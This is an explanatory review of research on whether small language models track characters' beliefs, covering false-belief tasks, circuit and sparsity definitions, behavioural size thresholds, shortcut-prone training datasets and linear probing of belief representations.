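# Theory-of-mind circuits in small language models: the search for sparse mechanisms that track other agents' beliefs

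## What would count as a theory-of-mind circuit?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to an agent, and to use them to predict or explain what the agent does. Suppose Anna paints a cup blue and leaves the room, and Ben repaints it red while she is away. Anna still thinks the cup is blue, but it is now red. Some language models, which are programs that continue a text one word or word-piece at a time, correctly complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its output, want to know which parts of such a model produce the difference between the two answers, and whether there are only a few of them.

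Parts of a model that have something to do with its answer are easy to find, but it is much harder to say when they count as a theory-of-mind circuit. Psychologists faced a similar problem decades before anyone studied the internals of a language model.

### The false-belief task

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) paper on chimpanzees. They called the ability to infer mental states a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the man wanted, but they took seriously the possibilities that she might have completed a sequence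 familiar from her own life or picked what she would do in his place.

Sarah could pass her test using only her own knowledge of the situation. A sharper test needs an agent with a false belief, so that the tester can tell an answer about the belief from an answer about the world. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test in which a character puts an object in one place, somebody moves it while the character is away, and the child has to point to where the character will look. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a catalogue entry that reprints their abstract, gives the pass rates: none of the three- to four-year-olds, 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Only about 20% of the four- to six-year-olds who failed had forgotten where the object started, so poor memory does not explain most of their failures. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta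 Frith simplified the design into the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. The cup story is the same test with a colour in place of a location.

In a false-belief task, a character misses a change, so the right answer about the character's belief differs from the facts. On its own the task proves little, because a child or a program that always names the first colour in the story will say "blue" and pass. Researchers therefore add a true-belief control, in which Anna stays in the room and watches Ben repaint the cup, so the right answer is "red". Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence mentions a belief ("John believes the book is in the") or only an action ("John looks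 for the book in the"), and which location comes first and which comes last in the text.

### What is inside the model

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description, and most work on circuits has adopted it.

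Information moves between positions only through attention heads. A head at position i gives every position j up to and including its own a score, which (leaving out a scaling factor) is

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix the model learned in training. The head converts the scores into proportions Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

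Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Suppose the model has reached the end of "Anna thinks the cup is", and a head at the last token copies colour words. Whether it copies "blue" or "red" depends on which word it attends to, and that depends on what earlier layers have written into the vectors at the last token, at "blue" and at "red".

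Between the attention layers sit MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). They transform the vector at each position separately and move nothing from token to token. After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number, its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the cup story the useful quantity is a difference,

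logit(blue) − logit(red) = ln [ p(blue) / p(red) ]

which is positive when the model favours "blue". Trott and colleagues measure belief answers with the same kind of quantity, applied to two locations.

Some claims in this field concern a model's weights, and others concern its activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every story. The activations are the vectors that the model computes from one text, so they change if Anna stays in the room. Evidence for a claim about weights does not support a claim about activations without further argument, or vice versa.

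### Circuits, and the example everyone follows

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that together carry out an identified behaviour. The idea goes back to *Zoom in* (Olah et al., 2020), which used features, or meaningful directions in a network's activations, as the components. Later work on language models has often used coarser components, especially whole attention heads.

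The precedent for this work is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that signal to the last position, where it steers a final group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they read from "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names when the heads outside it are neutralised. But the account has gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs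 after the first layer. The task remains a standard test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes gets the name wrong.

### Four things people call sparse

Wang and colleagues report that that circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. Calling a circuit "sparse" therefore means little without saying what was counted and out of how many, and researchers studying beliefs have counted at least four different things.

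*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system as a tool for interpretability research, reports a few "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. One head writes the belief that the text attributes to someone, and three others make corrections when a personal belief is involved.

One claim is that changing a tiny share of the model's weights damages its answers about beliefs. These weights may lie anywhere in the model.

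A unit is a single coordinate of an activation vector. The few-units claim is that a small set of units responds more strongly to texts about minds than to comparable texts about other things.

A mechanism can be sparse in the sense that it uses few directions, each a weighted combination of units. A small set of directions makes up a subspace. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) find eight-dimensional subspaces that control which colour a model gives as a character's belief. The residual vectors in these models have several thousand coordinates.

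These claims are close to independent. A model could mark Anna's belief by adding a very small amount to each of 4,000 coordinates for "blue" and subtracting it for "red". One direction would then carry the belief, but a search for belief units would find none because no single unit would stand out. However, a mechanism confined to a few units at one place in the model is also confined to a few directions there, since three units, for example, span only three directions.

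A mechanism can also involve few heads but many weights, or the reverse. In GPT-2 small, the residual vector has 768 coordinates, and each head consists of four matrices of 768 by 64, or nearly 200,000 weights. A mechanism in a single head may need all of them. But a mechanism that uses one weight from each head involves all 144 heads and only about a millionth of the model's weights. A mechanism that uses few directions can also involve many heads, since forty heads could each add a small amount along the same direction. So a study that finds a handful of directions has not replicated one that found a handful of heads.

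### Use, access and specificity

A circuit that copies colour words could be small in any of these senses, so size is not evidence of theory of mind. To count as a theory-of-mind circuit, a set of components would have to meet three further conditions.

One criterion is **use**, meaning that the model must rely on the components when it answers. An activation somewhere after "leaves the room" may well record that Anna has gone, because this helps the model continue the story in other ways, yet play no part when the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is". To show that the model uses the record, researchers have to alter the components and see whether the answer changes. Steele and colleagues, for instance, copy one low-dimensional slice of activations from a run in which Anna believes the cup is red into a run in which she believes it is blue, and the answer flips to "red". A search procedure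 optimized to flip answers can find a subspace that flips them without finding the mechanism the model ordinarily uses, so Steele and colleagues add further checks, including one that removes the subspace during a normal run.

The **access** condition requires that the components track what the agent could have seen or learned, not a surface cue that usually accompanies it. The same problem arises in animal research. *Chimpanzee minds* describes a "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", under which a chimpanzee groups pursed lips and bristling hair into a general category of threat display and expects a charge to follow. The chimpanzee can make this prediction correctly without a concept of anger. Language models are trained on a vast number of stories, so we should expect them to use comparable shortcuts.

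The cup story shows how hard they are to rule out. The table below applies five rules for completing "Anna thinks the cup is" to three versions of the story. The third version describes the same events as the first, but in reverse order: "Ben repainted the cup red after Anna had left. Before that, Anna had painted it blue."

| Rule | Anna leaves, Ben repaints | Anna stays and watches | First story, told in reverse |
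|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *blue* | *red* | *blue* |
| First colour in the text | blue | blue | red |
| Last colour in the text | red | red | blue |
| Colour that Anna painted | blue | blue | blue |
| First colour if Anna leaves, otherwise last | blue | red | red |
| Colour at the time Anna last saw the cup | blue | red | blue |

Four of the five rules pass the false-belief story. Two of those also pass the true-belief control, but one of the two merely reacts to the word "leaves", and it fails only when the order is changed. Someone could write a cleverer rule that passes all three versions and still ignores what Anna saw. No finite set of stories excludes every shortcut, which is a good reason to look inside the model, where it may be possible to see which rule is running.

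Experiments have found cues of this sort. Trott and colleagues found that both people and language models attribute false beliefs more readily after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found that verbs like "thinks" push models towards the false-belief answer even when the character saw everything. Steele and colleagues shuffle the order of clauses. They also put two colours in every false-belief item, because a model can simply copy the colour if the text contains only one. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with three billion parameters was right 94% of the time with one colour but only 28% with two, when guessing between the two would be right 50% of the time.

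The access condition also separates stated beliefs from inferred ones. A model can complete "Anna thinks the cup is" without any information about what Anna saw if the text includes "Anna believes the cup is blue", but it has to infer the belief if the text only describes who was in the room. *Mechanist* studies what it calls explicit propositional beliefs and locates its heads in the Pythia family. Rivière and colleagues gave Pythia models false-belief passages, in which the belief follows from who saw what, and every size they tried performed at chance. The two results are compatible, but heads that handle stated beliefs do not yet meet the access condition, and calling them "belief heads" overstates what they do.

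The last condition, **specificity**, is the most contentious. It requires the components to do something that general story tracking does not. Any competent reader keeps track of where things are and who did what, which Rivière and colleagues call situation modelling and test with completions such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". One could describe the rule in the bottom row of the table as tracking Anna's belief, or as looking up the state of an object at a certain time, which happens to be Anna's last moment in the room. If the same components answer "What colour was the cup at noon?" in the same way, then calling them a theory-of-mind circuit adds nothing to calling them memory for events.

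The condition should not require every part of the circuit to be exclusive to beliefs. A defender of the theory-of-mind reading could fairly object that minds, too, build special abilities out of general parts. The GPT-2 circuit supports this objection. Wang and colleagues found that it includes induction heads, a general-purpose component that continues repeated sequences, which in this circuit helped to signal which name was the duplicate. The condition should instead be that removing some part, or some arrangement of parts, spoils answers about what Anna thinks and leaves answers about the cup itself intact, which an experiment can test.

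### Why researchers use small models, and what they risk

Nearly all of this work requires access to the model's weights. Companies that offer their models only through an interface let researchers read little more than the output, so Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o's answers but could not intervene on its activations. Trott and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check whether a closed model saw the test stories in training, often do not know its size, and may lose access to it, as happened with the closed model in their earlier study. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, remove most of these obstacles. A few developers also publish copies saved at intervals during training, as with the Pythia and OLMo families, which lets researchers watch a behaviour appear.

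Small open-weight models (up to about 14 billion parameters) take less memory and computation to study than larger ones. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied models of 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters and ran the larger ones at lower numerical precision. Even so, the weights alone take up roughly 56, 140 and 405 gigabytes. Larger models also require more experiments, since disabling each attention head in turn takes 144 runs per sentence in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

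One risk of studying a small model is that a circuit found there may not exist in a larger one. *Zoom in* proposed universality, the idea that similar features and circuits appear across different models, as one of its three founding claims, but this hypothesis has to be tested in each case. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up in the same family, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names at all.

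The other, more basic risk is that the small model may not have the behaviour. A researcher can always rank a model's heads by their effect on some score and report the top few, even if the model is guessing. Prakash and colleagues chose their models for strong performance on belief questions, and the smallest they used has 14 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues found that three models of about three billion parameters failed their visibility test because they echoed the most recent colour they had read or answered unreliably. They set seven billion as the smallest size at which they could study the mechanism.

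## At what size do language models track what a character believes?

Steele and colleagues put the threshold at seven billion parameters. Other tests put it higher, and part of it disappears when the prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers have to establish the behaviour before looking for a circuit, because interpretability methods work just as well on a model that answers by shortcut. If a model completes every cup story with the last colour mentioned, a researcher who experiments on its activations will find heads that attend to the last colour word and copy it to the output, and disabling those heads will ruin the answers. The heads form a real circuit, but it copies colours and doesn't track beliefs. If the last colour in every test story also matched Anna's belief, tracing the circuit would not reveal that the model was using a shortcut.

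### Shortcuts, and the stories that block them

To detect echoing, researchers vary the order in which the two values appear, independently of which one is right. An echoing model then answers correctly whenever the right value comes last and never when it comes first. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but its accuracy on the two halves differs by 100 percentage points. Steele and colleagues call this difference the order gap and report it alongside accuracy.

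Putting two colours in every story blocks copying. The three-billion-parameter model that scored 28% under this control did worse than guessing because it tended to name the true colour when the question was about the belief.

Recognition of a famous test is the hardest shortcut to rule out. Psychologists have retold the Sally-Anne story for forty years, and it very probably appears many times in the web text used to train models. This possibility was central to an early dispute. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and he argued that the ability had emerged from training on language. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that small changes to the stories made the models fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of stress tests and reached a similar conclusion. *Traces of Social Competence in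 Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that models failed questions they had answered correctly before the changes, which suggested that their success had depended on surface patterns.

Later studies try to avoid the problem by using new stories. Trott and colleagues used 192 passages written from scratch for a 2023 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for these passages in the published training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. In the index of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, they found seven links to the archive that holds the passages, but the saved pages did not include the passages themselves.

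This rules out memorised answers, but a new story about wine in a garage still has the same plot as the old one about a marble in a basket: somebody puts an object down, somebody else moves it, and a question follows. A model could learn to answer with the original location whenever a story has this plot. The true-belief control detects this shortcut, and it matters more than any other control in this literature.

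### What surveys of many models found

Trott and colleagues ran the passages through 41 open-weight models from five families, with up to about 32 billion parameters. For each passage, they computed the log odds of the original location against the new one. They then fitted two regressions for each model, one with and one without a variable for whether the character had seen the move. Leaving the variable out made the predictions reliably worse for 14 of the 41 models, after correction for the number of tests.

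A model can be sensitive in this sense and still score only 50%. For example, a model with log odds of +3 when the character missed the move and +1 when the character watched it picks the original location both times, so it is right only when the character missed the move. Average accuracy over the 41 models was 56.4%. Versions of OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, while people who read the same passages averaged about 82.7%.

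Accuracy was about eight points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, whereas instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) and the number of training tokens made no reliable difference. But size was only loosely related to accuracy. In a supplementary run, Trott and colleagues tested seven bigger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive, but none scored above 73.4%.

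The same data bear on an old question in psychology about how much of human belief reasoning people could learn from language alone. Trott and colleagues used a model's log odds to predict the answers of 613 people, each of whom had completed one passage. If what the model had learned from the statistics of language explained the human answers, adding what the character saw would not improve the prediction, but it did for every model. The best model's log odds accounted for about 26% of the variation between passages in how people answered. These results show the limits of what these 41 models have learned from text, and a better model might explain more of the human answers.

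The result was different for the pull of the verb "thinks" towards the original location, where the human effect falls almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that the book isn't there, since a speaker who was sure would say "knows". A model can learn this implication from how people use "thinks", without working out what John saw.

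Kouwenhoven and colleagues show how much this verb distorts the scores. They tested 17 models, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same passages. Overall, each additional billion parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, but the whole gain came from the false-belief passages. Larger models did worse on the true-belief passages, which is odd because the character in those passages knows exactly what the reader knows.

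Their scores for the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of training show why. Each percentage in the table below covers 48 passages. A model that ignores what the character saw will name the original location equally often in both kinds of passage, so its two accuracies will add up to 100%. The "effect" columns give that sum minus 100, which is how many percentage points more often the model names the original location when the character misses the move.

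| OLMo 2 size | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "goes to get" | Effect | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 77% | 2 | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| 7B | 4% | 100% | 4 | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 13B | 54% | 90% | 44 | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 32B | 83% | 75% | 58 | 98% | 35% | 33 |

The 13-billion-parameter model is right on 94% of false-belief passages when the question contains "thinks". But it also names the original location in 81% of the true-belief passages, where the character watched the move, so most of its false-belief accuracy comes from the verb. Somebody who tested it only on standard false-belief questions would conclude that it had nearly mastered the task. There is much better evidence that the model takes account of what the character saw when it is asked the action question, even though its false-belief accuracy there is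 only 54%.

At seven billion parameters, the answer to the action question is almost always the object's present location, regardless of who saw what. At one billion parameters there is almost no effect, since two points amount to a single passage out of 48. For comparison, human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to an effect of about 65 points.

These figures are more useful for comparing model sizes than as exact scores. The four accuracies for the 13-billion model average 64%, below the 74.5% that Trott and colleagues report for finished versions of the same model on the same passages. The two teams used different checkpoints and different ways of calculating a word's probability from token probabilities.

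Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the verb itself affects the answers or only accompanies whatever does. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, they subtracted the activations on the "goes to get" versions from those on the matching "thinks" versions, leaving out the scenario under test. They then added the resulting vector while the model read an action question. In the middle layers, where the intervention worked best, this raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting the vector did the reverse. So something in the model's response to "thinks" pushes the answer towards the original location, whether or not that answer is right.

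Across the 17 models, instruction tuning after the main training phase raised accuracy and partly corrected the weakness on false beliefs with action questions. Further training to reason step by step also raised the overall score, but made the models depend even more on the verb.

### How the behaviour appears during training

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia publish intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can test when in training a model starts to pass. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B exceeded 80% on a standard test of English grammar within its first 25 billion training tokens, but took at least 300 billion to stay consistently above chance on the false-belief passages. Its grammar scores then remained stable, while its belief scores fluctuated for the rest of training.

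Rivière and colleagues compared the two families at similar sizes. The Pythia models saw 299 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models between 3.9 and 5 trillion. Averaged over all the checkpoints, OLMo 2 13B scored 48.5% on false beliefs and 64.2% on true ones. Pythia 12B scored 34.3% and 64.1%. The true-belief scores are practically identical, but Pythia's two figures add up to slightly less than 100, so it shows no sign of using what the character saw. It just favours the place where the object is now. (The OLMo average includes many early checkpoints and understates the finished model.)

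Parameter count alone does not determine whether a language model tracks what a character believes. Twelve billion parameters were not enough with Pythia's training, and several trillion training tokens were not enough for OLMo 2 1B. Rivière and colleagues found that size helped only in models trained on large amounts of text. The exact contribution of training volume is uncertain, because the two families also differ in other ways and Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of token count across finished models.

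In OLMo 2 13B the change also came late and rather suddenly, towards the end of the main phase of training. Accuracy on false beliefs with action questions jumped. The bias appeared at about the same time, when accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" collapsed.

Their control task produced the most damaging result for OLMo 2 13B. It uses the same 192 passages but asks about the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is, so the new location is always right. When the question said "Marta thinks", the model gave the original location the higher probability, although Marta had just moved the wine herself. The original location was favoured even more when the first character had a false belief, as if Marta shared David's ignorance. This fails the previous section's access condition, because a mechanism that follows what each agent could have seen would keep the two characters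 apart. The model correctly answered where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, so it was not generally confused about the plot. But when asked who had first put the object in its place, it tended to name the mover.

### The threshold between three and seven billion

Steele and colleagues use a simpler test. Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, the text states that Carol sees one of them and not the other, and the model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The order of painting varies independently of which painter Carol sees. They ran 200 items on each open model. Three models with about three billion parameters failed, while three with seven billion solved the task whichever painter acted last. The two groups include different model families, but Qwen2.5 appears in both, so differences between families do not fully explain the improvement with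 size.

The three small models failed in different ways. Pythia-2.8b repeated the last colour. Falcon3-3B was unreliable largely regardless of order. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, which most readers would call a pass, but it had an order gap of 28 points. Its accuracy was nearly 100% when the painter Carol saw acted last and a little over 70% when that painter acted first.

A simple model of the behaviour shows what such a gap can mean. Suppose that on a share t of the items the model goes by what Carol saw, and that on the rest it echoes the last colour. When the right colour comes last, both routes lead to it and accuracy is 100%. When it comes first, only the items in the share t are right. Then

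order gap = 1 − t

average accuracy = (1 + t) / 2

With a gap of 0.28, t is 0.72 and the average should be 0.86, almost exactly what Steele and colleagues measured. Other mixtures would also fit. For instance, the model might weigh both cues on every item and choose the last colour when the evidence about Carol is weak. Either way, the model seems to use what Carol saw much of the time and fall back on recency otherwise, so "fails" is slightly harsh. It is still a bad subject for tracing a circuit, because an average over all the items would blend two mechanisms.

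A small order gap is also limited evidence, because it rules out only answers that depend entirely on position. In this template the name after "sees" always belongs to the painter whose colour is right, so a model could find that name, look up the colour that goes with it, and pass in either order without representing what Carol knows. The text also states what she saw, whereas in the passages that Trott and colleagues used, the model has to infer this from who left the house and when. That probably explains much of the difference between a clean pass at seven billion parameters here and the four-point effect for OLMo 2 7B on action questions above.

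The threshold changes with the prompt. When four worked examples preceded the question (few-shot prompting), a three-billion-parameter model again reached 87% on the visibility test, this time with no dependence on order. The examples cannot have taught the model much about who sees what. More likely, they showed it what kind of answer was wanted, which brought out an ability it already had. Steele and colleagues accept that their zero-shot threshold, measured without examples, depends partly on how the ability is elicited.

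They found a different pattern when a story stated both a belief and the conflicting fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Four examples raised the score of the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Qwen2.5-7B to 95%. The same examples led the three-billion-parameter model to rely on the order of the clauses, and its answers about the belief got worse. The best current evidence is therefore that a three-billion-parameter model can sometimes work out a belief from what a character saw but cannot keep the belief separate from a competing fact. The mechanism that Steele and colleagues later describe supports this second ability by selecting between the belief and the fact.

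For beliefs about beliefs, the effect of prompting is larger still. On questions of the form "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", base Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters. But when the prompt split the question into two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes, the base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were right at least 99% of the time. Steele and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, and one of their own checks supports that caution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one version of the task but only 57 to 65% when the story was about a moved object, with an order gap of 60 to 70 points, because it was answering largely by position.

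### Can training give small models the ability?

Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, tested whether small models can learn theory of mind through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program compares the model's answers with the key, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. They trained the models on combinations of three sets of theory-of-mind questions (HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM) and tested them on held-out sets. The models improved on the kinds of question they trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds. When the score on one held-out set did rise, it rose at unpredictable points in training, and scores on the other sets did not rise. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had overfitted narrowly.

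Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* and offer an explanation for the disagreement. They audited eight datasets. They had a language model propose simple rules for getting the answers, turned each rule into a program, and flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 points on fresh items. They also flagged datasets in which superficial features of the wording, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. Hi-ToM was the worst. It asks questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, and always answering with the place where the object was when the outermost character (here Nathan) left the scene gets 95% of them right.

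Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. The smaller model rose from 49.5% to more than 93% on the questions it trained on and fell from 38.5% to below 33% on the others. The larger model's results were similar. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, led to the same outcome, so the problem was the data.

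On OpenToM, one of the sets that passed the audit, they got better results:

| Qwen2.5 size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | Reinforcement learning, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.6% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 60.1% |
| 7B | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 78.7% |

The training also transferred somewhat to questions about what one character thinks of another's mental state. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 74% on these after learning from questions about a single character's mental state, up from 46% before training. When Zhong and colleagues changed a detail so that the right answer flipped, accuracy fell by about 8 points for models trained with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and by 17 for models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

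Transfer to other datasets is the best test of whether this is a general ability, and it was modest. Accuracy on ToMATO, a conversation-based dataset, rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose by nine points, but ExploreToM is among the datasets that failed the audit, so a model could gain there by finding the shortcut. An audit of this kind can also miss shortcuts, since it finds only the rules that a language model proposes. The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning teaches small models whatever strategy earns reward on the training data, which is a shortcut when the data are flawed and something somewhat more general when they are cleaner.

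The last column shows that, at three billion parameters, the gain from reinforcement learning was 23 points smaller when the model had to answer at once than when it could write out its reasoning. A model that writes "Nathan left before the beans moved" can use that sentence when it answers, so part of the computation passes through the text. A circuit traced at the final answer would then show how the model copies a conclusion it has already written, which is much less interesting than how it reached that conclusion.

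### Why nobody has traced a belief circuit in a very small model

Interpretability researchers often study GPT-2, the Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. Yet no one appears to have published a circuit, for any model below three billion parameters, that covers every step from what a character saw to the model's answer about what the character believes. The closest result is the set of heads for stated beliefs that *Mechanist* reports in Pythia-1B.

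The behavioural results explain most of this gap. The answers of the Pythia models and OLMo 2 1B depend little on what a character saw, so these models lack the behaviour that a circuit would explain. The results do not prove that every model below three billion parameters fails, because the published averages cover several families. A recent small model with far more training than Pythia might do better than its size suggests if given a few examples in the prompt.

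Another way around the problem would be to build in the behaviour by training a tiny transformer only on belief stories. This also seems not to have been done. In 2017 and 2018 researchers trained memory networks, an older kind of neural network, on artificial false-belief stories, but critics soon found regularities in the data that let a model pass by following superficial rules. More recently, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short symbolic programs and described how it learned to look up the value of a variable. This is close to tracking the colour of a cup, but it involves no characters who could be wrong about the colour. A toy model of belief would need training stories as carefully balanced as the test stories above. Otherwise it would learn a shortcut, and any circuit found in it would implement that shortcut. Among ordinary language models,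 the smallest promising subject at present is probably Qwen2.5-3B with worked examples in its prompt, and only for beliefs that follow from what a character saw.

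## Can a character's belief be read from a small model's activations?

A model that wrongly completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red" may still encode in its activations that Anna missed the repainting. Its answers can't reveal this, so researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. Probes can predict what a character believes well above chance in models with seven billion parameters, even in one that gets most false-belief questions wrong. There is much less evidence that the models use this information.

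### How a probe works

The researcher starts with labelled texts. For example, the researcher adds either "The cup is blue" or "The cup is red" to the end of the cup story. Each text gets two labels, one for whether a reader who knows everything would accept the added statement and one for whether Anna would.

| Story | Statement | Reader's label | Anna's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna leaves, Ben repaints | The cup is blue | false | true |
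| Anna leaves, Ben repaints | The cup is red | true | false |
| Anna stays and watches | The cup is blue | false | false |
| Anna stays and watches | The cup is red | true | true |

The researcher then runs the model on every text and saves an activation vector x, usually from the last token, since only that position has access to the whole text. The probe turns x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

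Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p is close to 1 for texts labelled "true" and close to 0 for texts labelled "false". The language model doesn't change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on stories that weren't used in training, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher trains a separate probe for Anna's label and for the reader's label at each layer or attention head.

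The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute Anna's belief itself from activations that only record the words. A linear probe can't do this. The reader's label depends only on the colour in the statement, but Anna's also depends on whether she stayed, since "The cup is blue" is true for her if she left and false if she stayed. Suppose the model stores the colour along one direction and Anna's presence along another, and x is the sum of the two. Then the best choice of w and b gets three of the table's four rows right, or 75%. If a linear probe beats 75% on Anna's label, the model has probably already combined what happened with what Anna saw.

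### Beliefs in single attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) appear to have been the first to probe language models for characters' beliefs in this way. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, with stories from BigToM, a dataset GPT-4 generated by filling in templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the output of each attention head at the last token.

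In Mistral, probes could read the reader's label from many heads, and the best probe reached 97.8% accuracy. For the character's label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing. The exceptions were in the middle layers, where the best probe reached 78.3%. The top ten heads were all in layer 10, and all ten passed Zhu and colleagues' test against a 75% baseline.

The 75% baseline is also the highest accuracy a probe could reach using the two separate facts without their combination. Such a probe would get every item right for one kind of story and half for the other. The best head was about equally accurate on true-belief stories (80.7%) and false-belief stories (76.2%), so it probably carries the combination. But the margin over 75% is small, and the figures are averages over 100 random splits of the same stories. Reusing stories makes a result look more certain than it is.

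The much higher accuracy for the reader's label is weaker evidence. The event in these stories always changes something, so the reader's label is "true" whenever the statement describes the new state. In most of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the change is also for the worse: a monkey eats the mangoes, a wave damages the coral, the flowers wilt. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the statement describes something bad, without any information from the story. This cue doesn't help with the character's label, because the same statement is labeled true for the character in one version of the story and false in the other.

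The signal does not depend entirely on BigToM's style. Zhu and colleagues repeated the probing on ToMi, a set of short, formulaic stories about people moving objects between containers. Heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86.

### Twelve models and two controls

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 12 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. Six were Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including one instruction-tuned model. The researchers used BigToM again, but probed the residual stream instead of single heads.

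Accuracy on the character's label rose with model size and depended heavily on the model family. It reached about 80% in Llama 2 13B and about 60% in Pythia 12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. The Pythia result matches the behaviour described in the previous section, where the models' answers don't reflect what characters saw. The chat versions of Llama 2 did better than the base versions by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion, so tuning seems to matter most in small models.

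Probes could predict the reader's label from the first layers onwards, but the character's label only from the middle layers. This order would make sense if the model has to work out the character's belief from other information. But probes could also predict the reader's label with 95% accuracy in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model far too small to follow such stories reliably. The probe in that model is more likely detecting a cue in the statement than a representation of what is true in the story.

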